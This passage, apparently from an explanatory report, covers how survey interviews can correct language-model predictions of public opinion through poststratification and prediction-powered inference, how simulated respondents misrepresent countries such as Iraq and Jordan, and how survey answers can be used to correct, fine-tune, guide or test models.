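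MRP also requires the number of people in each cell, which censuses often don't publish. Suppose a census reports that 30% of a district's adults are over 60 and 40% never went to school, but not how many are in both groups. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 30% of adults. If 80% of people in both groups hold a view, compared with 40% of everyone else, support in the district could range from 40% to 52%. Assuming that age and schooling are unrelated gives 44.8%, but older people usually had less schooling, so this is probably too low.

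Marbach recommends reporting the whole range and provides software to calculate it. For a set of Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to distinguish areas with higher and lower support. They would be less useful in a country whose last census is decades old.

Poststratification also cannot correct for a characteristic that researchers didn't measure. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) stresses that the method needs variables closely related to the answer. For values, these might be religion, literacy or language, which are missing from many online surveys. If a sample includes no illiterate people, a census can show what share of the population they make up, but the model's estimate of their answers is a guess.

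### Correcting a model's predictions

A language model can predict how a person of a given age, sex and education would answer a question. Researchers could produce a million such answers for almost nothing, but they would share whatever bias the model has. *Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, uses interviews to measure that bias and remove it. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the basic formula:

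estimate = (1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

The first part is the average prediction for N people whose characteristics are known, usually from a census. The second is the average difference between what the n interviewees answered, Yᵢ, and what the model predicted for them, f(Xᵢ). Suppose the model predicts 60% agreement in the population and 58% among 200 interviewees, but 40% of the interviewees agreed. The model overestimated their agreement by 18 points, so the corrected estimate for the population is 42%.

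With ten interviews, the weighted average stayed near 50% because the text pulled it upwards. PPI, by contrast, removes the model's bias on average, however few interviews there are, but with very few the correction is unreliable.

The predictions make the estimate more precise, because the interviews only have to measure what the model failed to predict. If the predictions are well calibrated and N is large, the effective sample size is about:

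n_eff ≈ n / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the model predicts. At an R² of 0.1, 1,000 interviews used with the model are as informative as 1,111 without it. At an R² of 0.4, they are as informative as 1,667.

Wei and Zhu tested how large the gains are in practice, using 37 opinion questions and 46 health questions from two large American surveys, with over three million census records for each. They compared language models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with ordinary statistical models trained on survey answers. The table gives the average increase in effective sample size.

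| Source of predictions | Health | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on earlier years of the survey | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Statistical model trained on part of the same survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

For a survey of 1,200 people, a gain of 2.8% is equivalent to 34 more interviews. At Afrobarometer's fieldwork cost of $77 each, that would save about $2,600. The saving is worth having if the predictions are cheap, but it doesn't remove the need for interviews.

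Language models did better than statistical models where there was little survey data to learn from. On people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers. A statistical model trained on 100 answers reached 0.33, and it needed about 1,000 to match GPT-5-mini. In a community that nobody has surveyed, a statistical model has no earlier answers to learn from, but a language model may also predict poorly there, because this result comes from Americans' health, about which there is a great deal of text.

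Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested four ways of simulating answers, also in the United States, on one question each about diet, economics and politics. Without correction, the average error ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value. Correcting with 100 human answers reduced it to between 3% and 5%. This improvement came from the human answers, since 100 random interviews would have given an unbiased estimate without any model. The model added precision, but the average gain was only between 1% and 7%. The best method gained 14% on the diet question.

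To get these gains, Krsteski and colleagues had to multiply every prediction by a number λ between 0 and 1, chosen to make the final estimate as precise as possible. When they left λ at 1, the effective sample size fell by 32% to 43% on average. To see why, suppose predictions vary as much as real answers but have a correlation of only 0.2 with them. The difference between answer and prediction then has 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 times the variance of the answers, so 100 interviews give only as much precision as 63 would without predictions. With λ at 0.2, the ratio is 0.96, and 100 interviews give as much precision as 104.

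Wei and Zhu warn that PPI does not correct coverage or non-response bias in the survey. If interviewers spoke only Hindi, PPI would adjust the model's predictions to match Hindi speakers, even though the result is supposed to represent everyone.

### Where simulated respondents fail

Some researchers and companies want to replace interviews entirely with simulated respondents. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) compared simulated answers with a probability survey in Chile and found accuracy above 90% on questions about trust. However, accuracy varied a lot between questions, and the simulations matched people aged 45 to 59 best.

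*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a simple table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. On American attitudes, the best model only matched the table. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The comparison favours the table, which was built from real answers to the same questions, but it shows that what a model learns about a country from text is a poor substitute for asking people there.

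The models also exaggerated how much people's identity determines their opinions. Americans' political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. A model like this would be especially misleading about a little-known minority, because it would make the group look more uniform and more different from its neighbours than it is.

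In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) had nine openly available models predict answers to 160 World Values Survey questions in 59 countries. Most models were more accurate for richer countries and for those where more people use the internet. Accuracy was highest for Australia, North America and Europe, and lower for countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq.

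In Iraq, over 95% of respondents said they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% in the United States. The most accurate model predicted around 40% for both. Iraqis were almost unanimous, so the model could have predicted their answers correctly without capturing any differences within the country. On more than half of the questions, its predictions for Iraq were closer to Americans' answers than to Iraqis'.

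Jian and colleagues suggest that models fall back on the views of countries that appear more often in their training text. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much text each country had, and wealth, internet use and good government tend to go together. The models are also fairly old. Still, *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found a similar pattern. When asked to answer as a typical person, models gave answers like those of Catholic Europe. Naming a country moved the answers toward that country's, but not far enough, and they varied much less than real people's.

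The language of a question can greatly change a model's answer. When Jian and colleagues asked a model in English whether Jordanians would put freedom or security first, it chose freedom with complete certainty. When asked in Arabic, it gave security a 79% probability, much closer to the 90% of Jordanians who had chosen it. So the model had learned something about Jordanian opinion that the English question didn't bring out. Asking in a language with almost no written text is unlikely to help in the same way.

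Giving the models the same group's answers to three related questions was more reliable. It usually improved accuracy and narrowed the gaps between countries. For the most accurate model, one measure of those gaps fell by almost half. Even a short survey of a neglected group could therefore improve predictions about questions not in the survey.

### Four uses for the same answers

Researchers can use elicited answers to correct an estimate, fine-tune a model, write principles for it or test it.

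| Use | What the answers change | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an estimate | A figure for what a population thinks | Works with about 100 answers, and has a known margin of error | Covers only the questions people were asked |
| Fine-tuning | The model's behaviour in general | Can affect answers to new questions | Needs many answers, and the effects are hard to inspect |
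| Writing principles | The written rules used in training | Anyone can read and challenge them | Loses how many people hold a view and how strongly |
| Testing | Nothing directly | Reveals which groups a model gets wrong | Good survey answers don't guarantee good behaviour |

Correction helps a social scientist who wants to know what share of a community holds a view, but it leaves the model unchanged, so a member of that community who asks a chatbot for advice gets no benefit.

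Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and it can work well. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on 3,362 survey questions and reduced the gap between predicted and human answers by up to 46%, including on surveys the models hadn't seen. Krsteski and colleagues got mixed results with the same approach. On the economics and politics questions, the errors were 45% and 33%, close to the 48% and 31% they got by just describing each person to the model. On diet, which was unlike anything in the training data, the error was 181%. Training on human answers therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce them. In PLURAL, too, fine-tuned models kept only a fraction of the differences between countries.

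Krsteski and colleagues got the best estimates from a fixed number of human answers by using most of them to correct the model's estimates instead of to fine-tune the model. This finding applies to estimating opinion. A developer who wants a chatbot to behave differently has to change the chatbot's training or instructions, because correcting a percentage afterward doesn't affect its behavior.

Writing principles requires the fewest answers, because a single person can think of a good one. Participants can also check principles more easily than other uses of their answers, since they can read a sentence and object to it. But, as with the public constitution, a vague principle leaves much of its meaning to the model's interpretation.

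Testing is the easiest way to find out whether a problem exists, because it doesn't require retraining the model. If a survey shows that 90% of Jordanians choose security and a model predicts that none do, its developers have found a problem. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cautions that a model may express one value when asked directly and another in the text it writes. For example, it might agree that men should do half the housework and then write stories in which only women cook. Tests should therefore include ordinary requests as well as survey questions.

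The same answers can't safely be used for both training and testing, because a model may do well on answers it has already seen. A team with 1,000 interviews could set aside 300 at random for testing before doing anything else. The margin of error for the group as a whole would be almost 6 percentage points, small enough to catch the kind of mistake the models made about Iraq and Jordan. A team with 100 interviews would do better to use them all for correction or testing and not attempt fine-tuning.

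### What no formula settles

All these methods need a definition of the right answer for each person. If the right answer is what the person would say today, a survey of everybody would have no error, because f would be 1. But if it is what the person would think after learning more and reflecting, even a survey of everybody could be wrong. Meng's identity doesn't account for this error because it assumes that the data record the right answers.

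A Deliberative Poll provides a second set of answers, collected after participants have discussed the issue. Suppose 70% of villagers favour cash payments before the discussion and 55% afterwards. Prediction-powered inference could correct a model's estimate towards either figure, with a similar margin of error, so researchers have to choose between them according to their purpose.

Real disagreement between groups is a harder problem, because better measurement only makes it clearer. On the question about freedom and security, 70% of Americans chose freedom and 90% of Jordanians chose security. There are about 30 Americans for every Jordanian, so freedom wins by 68% to 32% if every person counts equally, but security wins by 60% to 40% if each country does. Security also wins under the rule used in Global Dialogues, which compares answers by their lowest support in any group, because that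 is 30% for security (among Americans) and 10% for freedom (among Jordanians).

A chatbot can avoid part of this conflict by considering who is asking, but then it may impose the majority's view on the one Jordanian in ten who disagrees. And some decisions, such as whether a model should help a government monitor its citizens, have to be the same for everyone. Weighting answers by population treats people equally but can leave small groups with no influence. Weighting by group protects them but gives each of their members more say than other people. More interviews would make the percentages more accurate, but they wouldn't establish which weighting rule is fair.
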